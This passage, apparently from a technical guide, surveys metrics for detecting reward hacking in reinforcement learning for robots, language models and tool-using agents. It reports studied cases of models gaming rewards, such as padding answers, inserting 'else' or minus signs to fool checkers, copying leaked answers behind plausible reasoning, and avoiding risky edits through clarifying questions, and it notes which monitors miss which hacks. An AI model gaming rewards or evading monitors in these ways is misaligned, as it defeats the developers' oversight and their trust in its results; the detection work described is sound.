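The Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance are both zero when the two policies agree. Suppose the trusted policy would keep the current COVID rules with 90% probability and tighten them with 10%, while the unknown policy gives each option 50%. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is then about 0.10 and the Hellinger distance about 0.11. The detector takes the average or the range (largest minus smallest) of these distances over the rollout.

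The table shows how well three versions worked. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 means every problematic policy scored higher than every acceptable one.

| Task and flaw in the reward | Policies (problematic) | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge, misweighting | 10 (7) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Highway merge, scope | 16 (9) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
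| Highway merge, speed replaces commute time | 23 (7) | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Highway bottleneck, misweighting | 12 (9) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| COVID, political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

These detectors were not reliable enough to use on their own. Each one scored below 0.60 on at least one task, and the average distances were close to guessing when speed replaced commute time in the reward, the flaw that led to the blocked ramp. An engineer has to choose a detector before knowing what the exploit will be, so the best score in each row overstates how well the detectors would work in practice.

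The samples were also tiny. The first row has seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, which makes 21 pairs to compare. The difference between 0.81 and 0.76 comes from a single pair.

### What later studies added

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, showed why comparing actions can fail. They reused the diabetes simulator but made the patient's health the goal and gave the policy a reward that put too much weight on the price of insulin. A policy could give only slightly less insulin than a sensible one at each step, so its actions would look normal, but the small differences would add up until the patient's glucose was far outside the healthy range.

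They tested the idea by penalizing policies during training for moving away from a sensible starting policy. Penalties based on actions left the patient's health score at −73,000 or below, no better than the starting policy's −72,600. Penalties based on which situations and actions the policy reached improved the score to between −48,900 and −47,600. The experiment tested how to prevent reward hacking rather than detect it, but the result probably applies to detection too, so an engineer should plot what happens to the patient or the robot as well as the commands.

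A deeper problem with using distance from a safe policy is that real improvements also increase it. In four small grid environments, Opryshko and colleagues compared a safe policy, a hacking policy and one trained on the true goal. They tested whether any strength of distance penalty would rank the policy trained on the true goal above the other two. In one environment, no strength did so in any of ten training runs, under any of four versions of the test. In another, some strength worked in 40% to 100% of runs. An alarm based on distance alone could easily go off because the policy had learned something useful.

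Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, try to prevent reward hacking by training a policy to do well under the worst true reward that still correlates with the flawed one. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the method also shows which features matter in that worst case. This could help engineers decide what to measure, although the researchers did not test it for that purpose.

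*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, 2025) reports the broadest detection result, covering 15,247 training episodes in 15 environments, including Atari games and MuJoCo robots. About 78% of the alarms were correct, and the detectors caught about 82% of the hacks. These results are encouraging, but they pool detectors for six categories of hacking, so they do not measure how well smoothness works by itself.

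### When smoothness is already in the reward

Smoothness is often part of the reward in robotics, so it can't serve as a side metric. Many teams that train humanoid robots penalize jumpy commands, which wear out the hardware. The standard reward that Jiang and colleagues describe also penalizes high torque, fast changes in torque, joint speed and acceleration, slipping feet, and joints that go past their limits. These penalties cover many of the physical metrics listed above. Smooth motion in such a run mainly reflects the penalty, so monitoring needs a metric that training does not constrain.

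Jiang and colleagues also trained a version without the penalties on effort and jumpy commands. On a difficult set of new motions, the robot's success rate rose from 91.8% to 95.3%, while its action rate rose from 0.54 to 1.46. High-frequency activity increased in 4,309 of 4,319 motion clips, so an alarm on smoothness would have gone off for almost all of them. The policy was too jittery to use on a real robot, but it wasn't hacking the reward, since it followed the requested motions better than before.

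The researchers then tried to get smooth commands without penalties in the reward. They added to the training loss (the overall quantity that the algorithm minimizes) a term that penalized abrupt changes in the commands. This brought the action rate back down to 0.56, but in some clips the final robots still swayed slowly, and strengthening the term did not stop it. This fits the earlier calculation, because a slow sway barely changes the command from one step to the next. A side metric needs to be left out of the loss as well as the reward, so in a run like this an engineer could track the sway of the robot's torso, which the smoothness term barely affects.

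Rewarding smoothness doesn't guarantee smooth movement either. Mysore and colleagues tested Neuroflight, a drone controller whose designers had carefully tuned its reward for smooth flight in simulation. In real flight, it followed the pilot's commands about as accurately as a conventional controller but drew 22.9 amps, compared with 8.1. Its $Sm$ in simulation had already been about 11 times the conventional controller's. Electric current is a useful check on a real drone because it reflects motor activity even when the tracking error is acceptable.

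Policies can also oscillate without reward hacking. In a toy task by Mysore and colleagues, the ideal action was to move by the remaining distance to the target. The trained policies tended to overshoot the target and then oscillate around it, although there was no loophole to exploit. Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, still describe rapid oscillation as characteristic of deep reinforcement learning.

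The normal level also depends on the training algorithm. On a standard pendulum-balancing task, Mysore and colleagues measured an $Sm$ about five times as high for one common algorithm, DDPG, as for another, PPO. A smoothness reading is therefore most useful when engineers compare it with readings from earlier checkpoints in the same run.

There is little direct evidence that smoothness gives early warning of reward hacking. Pan and colleagues compared finished policies, and Jiang and colleagues studied jittery movement without a hack. Nobody seems to have run an experiment that leaves smoothness out of both the reward and the loss, lets a hack develop, and measures the lead time of a smoothness alarm. For now, such an alarm is a reasonable prompt to watch a video of the robot, but not enough to justify stopping a run.

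### A rule for choosing

Engineers should prefer metrics tied to the physics an exploit depends on. A policy that gets free energy from the floor may learn to send smooth commands, but it still has to touch the floor, so contact force and the energy balance are harder to disguise. A car that blocks a ramp has to stand still, so its speed is also hard to disguise. For each exploit they can imagine, engineers can ask whether the policy could easily return the metric to normal while keeping the benefit. If so, they should look for a different metric.

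## Choosing metrics for models that write text

A robot has to touch the floor, but a language model has no comparable physical constraint. It can easily add a heading, repeat a point or double the length of an answer, so few text metrics are hard for it to manipulate. These metrics are still useful because training puts little pressure on a model to manipulate a metric that training doesn't use. But each metric can change for several reasons, which engineers need to know before they can interpret a change.

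### Answer length

Engineers usually measure length as the average number of tokens per answer. They should also record the share of answers that hit the maximum length, because the average can't show growth beyond that limit.

The best-known cause of growing length is a flaw in the reward. Training on human preferences usually relies on a *reward model*, a network that learns to predict which of two answers people would prefer. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes early findings by Singhal and others that answers grew steadily longer as models padded them with repeated statements, complex formatting and empty phrases. Much of the apparent improvement came from this added length. Human raters had often taken length as a sign of thoroughness, and the reward models had learned from their choices to score longer answers higher.

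Engineers can check a reward model for length bias before training starts. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests reward models on grade-school math questions, each with a concise correct answer, a verbose correct answer and an incorrect answer. If a reward model prefers an incorrect answer to a correct one because of their length, longer answers during training are more likely to be padding.

Length can also grow when the reward comes from a checklist. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical and science questions. A *verifier* (another language model) checked each answer against a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for that question. For each subject, they trained once with a weak verifier and once with a strong one. Three other language models, which did not see the rubric, then compared answers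 from the trained and original models and rated overall quality from 1 to 7.

| Run | Growth in answer length | Change in overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, weak verifier | 4.1 times | −2.26 |
| Medical, strong verifier | 2.8 times | −0.95 |
| Science, weak verifier | 2.4 times | −1.65 |
| Science, strong verifier | 1.6 times | −0.31 |

Within each subject, the run whose length grew more also lost more quality. But length grew more in the medical run with the strong verifier than in the science run with the weak one, and the medical run lost less quality, so using one threshold for both subjects would have ranked those two runs wrongly.

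### How GRPO can lengthen wrong answers

Length can also grow when nothing is wrong with the reward. Leaving out a safeguard against large updates, GRPO maximizes

$$J=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\rho_{i,t}\,A_i$$

where $G$ is the number of answers in the group, $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, $A_i$ is its advantage (negative if it scored below the group's average), and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the new probability of token $t$ divided by its old probability.

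The problem is the division by $|o_i|$, the answer's length in tokens. If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, and one is 100 tokens long and the other 400, each token in the short answer gets a weight of −0.01 and each token in the long one gets −0.0025. Training therefore penalises each token of the short answer four times as heavily, which favours long answers among the wrong ones. The same division favours short answers among the correct ones.

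*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified this bias and tested a correction called Dr. GRPO. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on competition math, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward's growth had slowed. Dr. GRPO limited this lengthening, and wrong answers on the test questions were substantially shorter than under GRPO. But Dr. GRPO also stops dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

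*RL in Name Only?* (2025) found further evidence of this bias, as models trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer outputs than models trained only on correct ones. The bias also appears in PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* examined five popular open-source implementations of PPO and found that all five divided by answer length, although the PPO formula does not.

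The size of the effect is less clear. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that it is usually small in GRPO, because the pushes from correct and incorrect answers roughly balance, and larger in GSPO, a related algorithm that uses the probability of whole answers. It also argues that answers tend to get shorter when most are correct and longer when most are wrong, so the same code could have opposite effects on easy and hard problems.

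A popular alternative divides the loss by the total number of tokens in the group. But *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) shows that this introduces its own bias. If wrong answers are on average twice as long as correct ones, they get twice the total weight in the update. Engineers should therefore check that two runs average the loss in the same way before comparing their answer lengths.

### Why length should be split by correctness

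Longer answers can also be a good sign, since harder problems often take more steps. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, length rose along with reward even under Dr. GRPO, which removes the averaging bias, so that bias can't explain all of the growth.

The average alone doesn't distinguish these causes. If $p$ is the share of correct answers, and $L_c$ and $L_w$ are the average lengths of correct and wrong answers, then the overall average is

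$$L=p\,L_c+(1-p)\,L_w$$

The table shows three hypothetical runs in which the average rises from 500 tokens to 550.

| What happened | Correct answers | Length if correct | Length if wrong | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 50% | 400 | 600 | 500 |
| GRPO's averaging favoured long wrong answers | 50% | 400 | 700 | 550 |
| The reward model favoured padding | 50% | 450 | 650 | 550 |
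| The model solved harder problems | 70% | 520 | 620 | 550 |

Correct answers can get longer on average during training even if the model solves the old problems exactly as before. If the old problems still take 400 tokens, the newly solved ones take 820, and two in seven correct answers are to new problems, the average is 520. To separate padding from harder problems, engineers can compare lengths only on prompts that an earlier and a later checkpoint both answer correctly.

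*R²PO* (2026) reports that between an early and a later checkpoint in GRPO training, correct answers stayed at 212 tokens while wrong answers grew from 281 to 295. This is the expected pattern, but the researchers measured it on only 100 questions, so the growth could be partly noise.

Wrong answers tend to be longer than correct ones even when nothing is wrong with training, since a model that hasn't found a solution may keep generating attempts. *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning* (2026) discusses this pattern, which was stronger in DeepSeek-R1 and a large Qwen model, both trained with GRPO or a variant, than in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A length gap between correct and wrong answers is therefore normal, and engineers should look for changes in it.

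It is not safe to reuse a length threshold from another task. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested several ways of predicting whether an answer was wrong. Length became less accurate on new data for all eight models, and it transferred worst of the signals tested.

The split also depends on a reliable correctness check. If a policy has learned to exploit flaws in the answer checker, its hacked answers count as correct, so a sudden change in $L_c$ would be a reason to read some of the answers that passed. Once engineers add a length penalty to the reward, length is no longer a side metric.

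### Style and word frequencies

A short program can count headings, list items, bold text, disclaimers and stock phrases such as "you're right that". It can also count self-praise, such as a closing sentence that declares the answer complete and accurate. Engineers should record each count both per answer and per 100 words, because an answer that doubles in length will often have twice as many list items even if its style hasn't changed.

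Rubrics can encourage these habits because they mostly reward an answer for containing something. In the rubrics Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria of this kind, such as mentioning a fact, including a disclaimer or using a certain format. Another 8.6% went to criteria that required the judge to check facts or the answer to avoid something. During training, the model went from meeting 27.6% of the "include this" criteria to meeting 42.5%, while the share it met of the others fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Earlier work they cite found that models wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool a verifier.

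A medical model may add disclaimers because its answers needed them, so a rise in disclaimers isn't necessarily reward hacking. Engineers can check by reading a sample of answers to see whether each disclaimer applies to the question or the same sentence appears everywhere.

Lists of known phrases miss exploits that nobody expected. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, built a coding task whose reward accepted any program containing the keyword "else", and the trained models added pointless "else" statements. In a math task, their checker accepted any negative number as correct, and models learned to put a minus sign before their answers. Counting "else" statements and negative answers should reveal both hacks, but few engineers would think to count them beforehand.

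One solution is to compare the frequency of every word and symbol with its frequency at the start of training:

$$\text{change}=\log_2\frac{(c_{\text{now}}+1)/N_{\text{now}}}{(c_{\text{start}}+1)/N_{\text{start}}}$$

Here $c$ is the number of answers that contain the word, $N$ is the total number of answers, and adding 1 avoids division by zero. A change of 1 means the word appears in about twice the share of answers, and a change of 3 means about eight times the share. If engineers test 10,000 words and flag changes that would occur by chance 1% of the time, they should expect about 100 false alarms even if nothing has changed. Reading answers that contain the 20 words with the largest changes is more practical.

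Word counts also need a baseline from before training. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found words such as "Aha" and "wait" in the output of DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero. Researchers had treated these words as signs that reinforcement learning had taught a model to reflect on its work. Self-reflection became more common after training, but it was not necessarily associated with higher accuracy.

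The largest gap in these metrics is that they don't measure meaning. In their survey, Wang and colleagues distinguish phrases that signal agreement from a deeper form of *sycophancy* (telling users what they want to hear), in which a model argues for the user's view and leaves out evidence against it. A model can do this without using any stock phrases.

### Entropy

*Entropy* measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. At token $t$ of an answer, it is

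$$H_t=-\sum_v \pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, and the sum covers every token $v$ that could come next. Engineers average this over all the tokens in a batch. If a policy is split evenly between two tokens, its entropy is 0.69. If it gives one of them 99%, its entropy is only 0.06.

Entropy usually falls during training because the policy concentrates on outputs that earn reward. A very fast fall hinders learning, because GRPO has no learning signal once all the answers in a group earn the same reward. In one of Verma's runs, the entropy of a search agent collapsed at step 30, and in later versions it rose out of control. When entropy collapses and then explodes, Verma advises looking first at entropy, the spread of rewards and answer length together.

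Low entropy is weak evidence of reward hacking, because a model's entropy can be equally low whether it has learned to solve a problem or to copy a leaked answer. Entropy can also stay high while a model hacks, if the model words the same exploit in many different ways. Some training recipes include a bonus for entropy, so entropy is not a side metric in those runs.

### KL divergence

For a whole answer $y$ with $T$ tokens, the KL divergence between the policy $\pi$ and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ (usually the model from which training started) is

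$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right]$$

Engineers estimate KL divergence by sampling answers from the policy and adding up the log ratios. They often divide by the number of tokens so that long answers don't dominate. KL divergence can be a side metric when a fixed rule checks the answers, because teams then often drop the usual KL penalty, as *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* notes.

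Its main weakness is that it can miss an exploit concentrated in a few tokens. For example, a model might write 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer and learn to put a minus sign in front of every final answer. If the reference model would write that minus sign 1% of the time, the log ratio at that token is $\log 100\approx 4.6$, which adds only 0.0023 to the average over 2,000 tokens.

Now add a harmless change. At each token, the policy raises the probability of its favourite word from 60% to 70% and lowers that of one alternative from 40% to 30%. The KL divergence per token is

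$$0.7\log\frac{0.7}{0.6}+0.3\log\frac{0.3}{0.4}\approx 0.0216$$

The harmless change therefore contributes more than nine times as much as a hack that appears in every answer. Together they bring the average to 0.0239, which an engineer would have little reason to find more suspicious than 0.0216. If only half the answers had the unwanted minus sign, the average would be 0.0224.

Plotting KL divergence separately for the first sentence, the reasoning and the final answer would make a local exploit like this one much easier to find, though not one that spreads across the whole text. In this example, the log ratio at the start of the final answer would be about 4.6, far above the average elsewhere.

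The survey by Wang and colleagues reports that reward hacking often occurs even under strict limits on KL divergence. For instance, a policy can adopt a flattering tone without changing the total divergence much. Wang, Joshi and colleagues plotted KL divergence for a model that learned to hack and one trained without a loophole. It rose similarly in both, so it did not reveal the hack.

### Reasoning effort

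A hack is often easier than the real task, so a hacking model may know its answer long before it finishes its written reasoning. Wang, Joshi and colleagues turned this idea into a metric called *TRACE* (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), which they presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. It works as follows:

1. Take an answer and the reasoning that the model wrote before it.
2. Cut the reasoning off at several points, such as 25%, 50% and 75% of its length.
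3. At each point, make the model give a final answer immediately. For math, the researchers sampled five answers at each cut.
4. Calculate the average reward at each point, using the same reward as in training.
5. Plot the average reward against the share of reasoning kept, and take the area under the curve.

The TRACE score is the area under the curve of a model's pass rate against the share of its reasoning it has completed. If an honest model passes 0%, 0%, 20%, 40% and 100% of the time after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its reasoning, its score is about 0.28. If a model that copies a leaked answer passes 80% of the time with no reasoning and always passes after that, its score is about 0.98. The researchers flag an answer if its score is above the model's average score before training.

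The researchers tested TRACE on the two faulty checkers and on two kinds of leaked answer. In the math task, the prompt contained the correct answer, disguised as the problem's ID number. In the coding task, the prompt contained a solution and an instruction not to use it. To label the hacks, they either put a wrong hint in the prompt or repaired the checker, then recorded which answers failed.

TRACE improved detection by more than 65% over the strongest monitor for math, a 72-billion-parameter language model that looked for signs of cheating in the reasoning. For code, it improved detection by more than 30% over a 32-billion-parameter monitor. These comparisons use the F1 score, which is high only if a detector finds most of the hacks and most of its alarms are correct. In one test on a 3-billion-parameter model, TRACE reached almost 1.0 on math, compared with about 0.7 for the monitor.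 On code, TRACE reached only 0.6, but the monitor stayed below 0.1.

Reasoning length was a poor substitute for the TRACE score. It changed similarly in the hacking and honest models, while the TRACE score rose sharply only in the hacking model. The reward didn't depend on length, so a model could copy the leaked answer and still write a full page of plausible steps. In one example, the model made a mistake in its working and then switched to the leaked answer at the end.

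TRACE can also help find an unknown loophole. The researchers divided answers into two groups by their scores and asked a language model to compare the groups. The model identified the problem ID as the source of the leak.

TRACE has several weaknesses. Multiple-choice answers are easy to guess, so an honest model can score highly without much reasoning. A model that keeps writing after it has solved an easy problem also gets a high score. The researchers suggest measuring this effect on clean questions and adjusting the threshold. TRACE also cannot work if there is no reasoning to cut, and their smallest model stopped writing out its reasoning when it learned to exploit the "else" loophole.

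TRACE could also miss a hack that takes a lot of work. When the researchers disguised the leaked answer as a calculation with several steps, models still learned to use it, but they tended to write the calculation down. The 72-billion-parameter monitor detected these cases better than it detected simple copying. Monitors and TRACE therefore seem to complement each other. TRACE needs much more computation than counting words, so it makes sense to run it on a sample of answers at each checkpoint.

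### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues wanted a metric for open-ended questions that did not need another judge. Their *self-internalization gap* measures how much a policy's writing changes when it is given the rubric. If training works as intended, the policy should learn to meet the criteria without being given them.

To calculate the gap, the researchers put each question's rubric into the policy's instructions and sampled ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculated the average log-probability per token of each answer twice, once with the rubric ($\ell_{\text{rubric}}$) and once without it ($\ell_{\text{plain}}$):

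$$\Delta=\frac{1}{300\times 10}\sum_{i=1}^{300}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\left[\ell_{\text{plain}}(o_{ij})-\ell_{\text{rubric}}(o_{ij})\right]$$

The gap is normally negative because the answers are more likely under the instructions that produced them. If an answer's log-probability averages −0.8 per token with the rubric and −1.1 without it, the answer contributes −0.3. A gap close to zero means the policy already writes much as it would if it could see the rubric. The negative of the gap estimates KL divergence per token, but it compares the policy with a version of itself that has the rubric, instead of with the starting model.

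The researchers compared the gap with scores from a panel of three stronger language models, which applied the same rubrics but were not used in training. In each of the four runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's score during training was between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak verifier, the training reward kept rising until the end or almost the end, although the panel's score had peaked much earlier. In every run, the gap and the panel's score peaked within 100 steps of each other.

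They also repeated the medical run with the weak verifier on larger models. The gap and the panel's score peaked together at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter model and at step 200 for the 14-billion-parameter one. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the gap peaked at step 325 and the panel's score at step 400. Stopping at the gap's peak would have given a panel score at most 0.13% below the best, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below for stopping at the highest training reward.

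These results are promising, but the gains in the panel's score are small, and the researchers trained only one run per setting. An engineer also can't recognise a peak until the metric has started to fall, so the actual warning is shorter than the gap in steps.

Results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, are stronger evidence for stopping early. The 7-billion-parameter model's score peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its improvement.

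A serious limitation of the gap is that it doesn't detect flaws in the rubric. With the strong verifier, the gap in the medical run kept improving until the last checkpoint. But when judges compared the final answers without a rubric, they preferred the original model on 78.4% of questions. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. If a rubric leaves out something important, a policy can move steadily closer to the rubric while its answers get worse.

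### The Cluster Separation Index

Other metrics use a neural network's internal representation of an answer. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained a reward model that compresses each answer into a short list of numbers. The training objective rewards keeping information that predicts human preferences and penalizes keeping anything else. Each list can be treated as a point in space, and answers that GPT-4 labelled as hacked usually lay far from those the language model wrote before reinforcement learning.

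The researchers summarize this distance with the *Cluster Separation Index* (CSI). First, they group the policy's current answers into clusters $C_i$ of nearby points and find the centre of each cluster. They then measure the distance $d_i$ from each centre to the nearest answer from the starting model. Finally, they multiply each distance by the number of answers in the cluster, $|C_i|$, and add up the results:

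$$\mathrm{CSI}=\sum_i |C_i|\,d_i$$

If 1,000 answers form one cluster at a distance of 0.5, the CSI is 500. If 100 of them move into a new cluster at a distance of 10, the CSI rises to 1,450. Engineers need to use the same number of answers each time, because the index grows with sample size.

When the researchers trained a chatbot with an ordinary reward model, the CSI jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. Across sixteen datasets, sudden jumps in the CSI consistently coincided with the appearance of distant points, partly because the CSI is defined to measure distance. The evidence that the CSI detects hacking comes from GPT-4's labels, and GPT-4 looked for known problems such as excessive caution, ignoring the user's request and meaningless repetition. A new kind of hack might not appear as a distant cluster.

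The index depends on InfoRM's compressed representation. In an ordinary reward model, distant points did not reliably correspond to hacked answers. But a team can train InfoRM separately and use it only for measurement, without training the policy on its reward. The same text then always has the same representation, which avoids having internal features change along with the policy. The researchers tested models of up to 7 billion parameters and note that the index reacts with some delay.

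A follow-up, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), found that hacked and normal answers overlapped heavily under the CSI's straight-line distance. They separated clearly under *Mahalanobis distance*, which accounts for how much normal answers vary in each direction. For example, a move of 2 units counts as 4 in a direction where normal answers have a standard deviation of 0.5, but as only 0.5 where their standard deviation is 4.

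The follow-up replaces the CSI with the share of answers so far away that fewer than 1% of the starting model's answers should be as distant. This share is easier to interpret than the CSI because it should be about 1% if nothing has changed. It stayed low early in training and then rose sharply when the policy trained against an ordinary reward model. The researchers tested it on four language models and fifteen datasets.

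Researchers have also proposed internal signals that take less compute. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes *energy loss*, a sharp drop in the size of the activity in the policy's final layer as the policy starts to ignore the prompt. The policy already computes this activity when it writes, so recording it adds very little computation.

| Metric | Likely cause of movement | Main blind spot |
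|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | Padding, the way training averages the loss, or harder problems | Hacks that leave length unchanged |
| Length split by correctness | Longer wrong answers suggest averaging bias; longer answers to already solved prompts suggest padding | A faulty check of correctness |
| Headings, lists and stock phrases | A judge or rubric that rewards presentation | Misleading content in a normal style |
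| Word frequencies | A keyword or symbol that earns reward, or a change of topic | Changes in meaning without a change in wording |
| Entropy | Growing confidence or unstable training | Confident hacks look like confident solutions |
| Average KL divergence | Any broad change in wording | Exploits in a few tokens |
| TRACE score | A shortcut to the answer, easy questions or unnecessary reasoning | Hacks that need long reasoning or come with none |
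| Self-internalization gap | Progress towards the rubric, or a loss of it | Flaws in the rubric |
| Cluster Separation Index | A new group of unusual answers | Hacks that resemble normal answers to the measuring model |

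## Choosing metrics for agents that use tools

An *agent* is a language model that can act between pieces of text, for example by running a search, editing a file or executing a program. Each of these actions is a *tool call*. A *turn* is one cycle in which the model writes something, usually calls a tool, and receives the result. Engineers can count tool calls as easily as words, and they learn more from the counts about how the agent worked. They need to interpret the counts carefully, because either a rise or a fall can be a sign of trouble.

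### What an agent's log records

Verma's search agent, the main example in this section, answered factual questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Verma logged one line of data for every rollout. For a question about the capital of Burkina Faso, the line lists the agent's three queries, the documents it retrieved, whether it changed its query after a failed search and whether the retrieved text supported its answer. The answer begins "Ouagadougou is the capital", but its exact-match score is 0 because exact match rejects extra words. An engineer with only the score might have blamed the search. Verma used these logs to trace many errors on one set of questions to imprecise answers like this one, and errors on another set, about obscure subjects, to failed searches.

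| Metric | What a fall can mean | What a rise can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per task | Guessing from memory, a shortcut, or better planning | Busywork or harder tasks |
| Turns per task | Giving up early, or working faster | Going in circles, or harder tasks |
| Share of queries that repeat an earlier one | Better searching, or hardly any searching | A stuck agent, or payment for activity |
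| Share of malformed calls | The agent has learned the format | Unstable training, or a way to avoid a bad score |
| Files and websites used outside the task | Usually harmless | Looking up answers or changing the tests |
| Share of answers that retrieved text supports | Guessing | Better research, or copying from the sources |

Before relying on a count of an agent's tool calls, engineers should check that the agent made every call in the log. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined 2,334 airline customer-service records from a public ranking of agents. To grade a rollout, the software carried out the correct solution in the same simulated booking system the agent had used, and the system logged those steps as the agent's actions. The grader's actions appeared in 68% of the records. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls, but the log showed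 the complete correct sequence.

Cutting off the end of each record does not fully solve this, because the grader's actions sometimes appear in the middle. Counting the calls in the model's own output is safer. Liu found that the software also miscounted tokens, reporting exactly double the true number in 70 of 134 runs and the correct number in 46, so comparisons between runs were wrong too.

### Too few calls

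Verma compares two equally accurate agents, one that searches and one that guesses, but gives no figures, so the numbers here are invented. Both agents answer 60 of 100 familiar questions correctly. The searcher averages 1.8 searches per question, and retrieved text supports 56 of its correct answers. The guesser averages 0.1 searches, and retrieved text supports 5. On 100 questions about events after the model's training data ends, the searcher might get 54 right and the guesser 8. The search and supported-answer counts show the difference between the agents before anyone has written those new questions.

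The number of searches is less informative when the reward includes a bonus for searching. *MultiAgent-OPD* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes training a team in which a leader assigns work to searchers and passes their reports to an answerer. Up to a tenth of the leader's reward is a bonus that grows with the number of steps that include a search and stops growing at six. A healthy number of searches in such a team may therefore reflect only the bonus.

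*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trained its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of real users. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. The engineers noticed this shortcut because the share of responses with edits was falling, and they changed the reward.

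A simple count is useful here because a clarifying question can look reasonable in a single conversation, and the pattern appears only across many conversations. The account shows that the metric helped find a shortcut, but not how early the warning came.

A low search count can be harmless, because a model doesn't need to search for a fact it already knows. Many agents search too often. *SAAS* (2026) measured how often trained agents searched on questions they could answer without searching. The best method still did so 45.9% of the time on average, and two others did so almost always, so fewer searches on such questions would be an improvement.

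To tell guessing from efficiency, engineers can run the starting model without tools on a fixed set of questions, mark the ones it answers correctly, and then track the agent's searches separately for the two groups. If the agent searches less only on questions the starting model could already answer, it is probably becoming more efficient. If it also searches less on the others and its accuracy there does not improve, it is probably guessing. The starting model gets some answers right by luck, so running it several times on each question would separate the groups more reliably.

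A low turn count can also come from a limit in the software. Verma at first blamed the model for failing questions that needed several searches, but the model was running out of turns. Raising the limit to four in a resumed training run improved accuracy on those questions by about 15 percentage points. Engineers should therefore plot the share of rollouts that hit the limit next to the average number of turns.

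### Too many calls

Verma also trained the agent with a reward for correctness alone, including partial credit for answers that shared words with the reference answer. The agent started making far more searches than the questions needed. Many were redundant or nearly identical, and the answers did not improve. Someone watching a dashboard that showed only activity could have mistaken this for thorough research.

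The evidence for this finding is thin. It comes from one author's runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, and the book gives no call counts for the spamming. The correctness-only run also stopped learning before Verma ended it at around step 600, so the extra calls may have been a symptom of that breakdown. A cleaner test would keep the agent's usual five-part reward and remove only the penalty for tool calls. Verma started such a run but paused it at around step 250, and the book lists the result as pending.

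Other parts of the evidence are incomplete too. The run without a reward for grounding ran out of memory at around step 618, and the run without a penalty for redundant searches had not started. The book also leaves the best agent's average accuracy unresolved, because two evaluations with 500 questions per dataset gave 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma's explanation for the spamming is plausible, but it still needs to be tested in a completed run.

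*One Policy Is Enough* (2026) gives clearer numbers for a different reward. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to use chemistry tools, rewarding it for making the required calls with no penalty for extra ones. After 100 steps, it made 18.33 calls per question, compared with an average of 3.15 in the correct solutions. About half of the calls repeated a tool it had already used, and 97% of rollouts used up their budget without giving an answer. When the researchers also rewarded the share of calls that were necessary, the number of calls came within 0.1 of the average for the correct solutions.

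The chemistry reward gave credit directly for tool calls, so the number of calls was not a side metric there. The number of repeated calls was closer to being a side metric, and it would have revealed the problem even if no one knew how many calls each question needed.

Some redundant searching is normal. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) studied six agents and found that, after they first retrieved the right evidence, 57.9% to 74.0% of their later search episodes added nothing new. A fixed limit, such as allowing at most half the searches to be redundant, would trigger constant alarms. Engineers should instead compare the share of redundant searches with that of earlier checkpoints on the same tasks.

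The number of different queries is useful to track alongside the total. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one agent's average rose to more than six different queries during training, while the averages of two others fell. The researchers interpret the fall as shallow or repetitive searching, but the agents may instead have needed fewer queries because their first ones were better. Engineers should check whether the searches still find the answer before choosing between these explanations.

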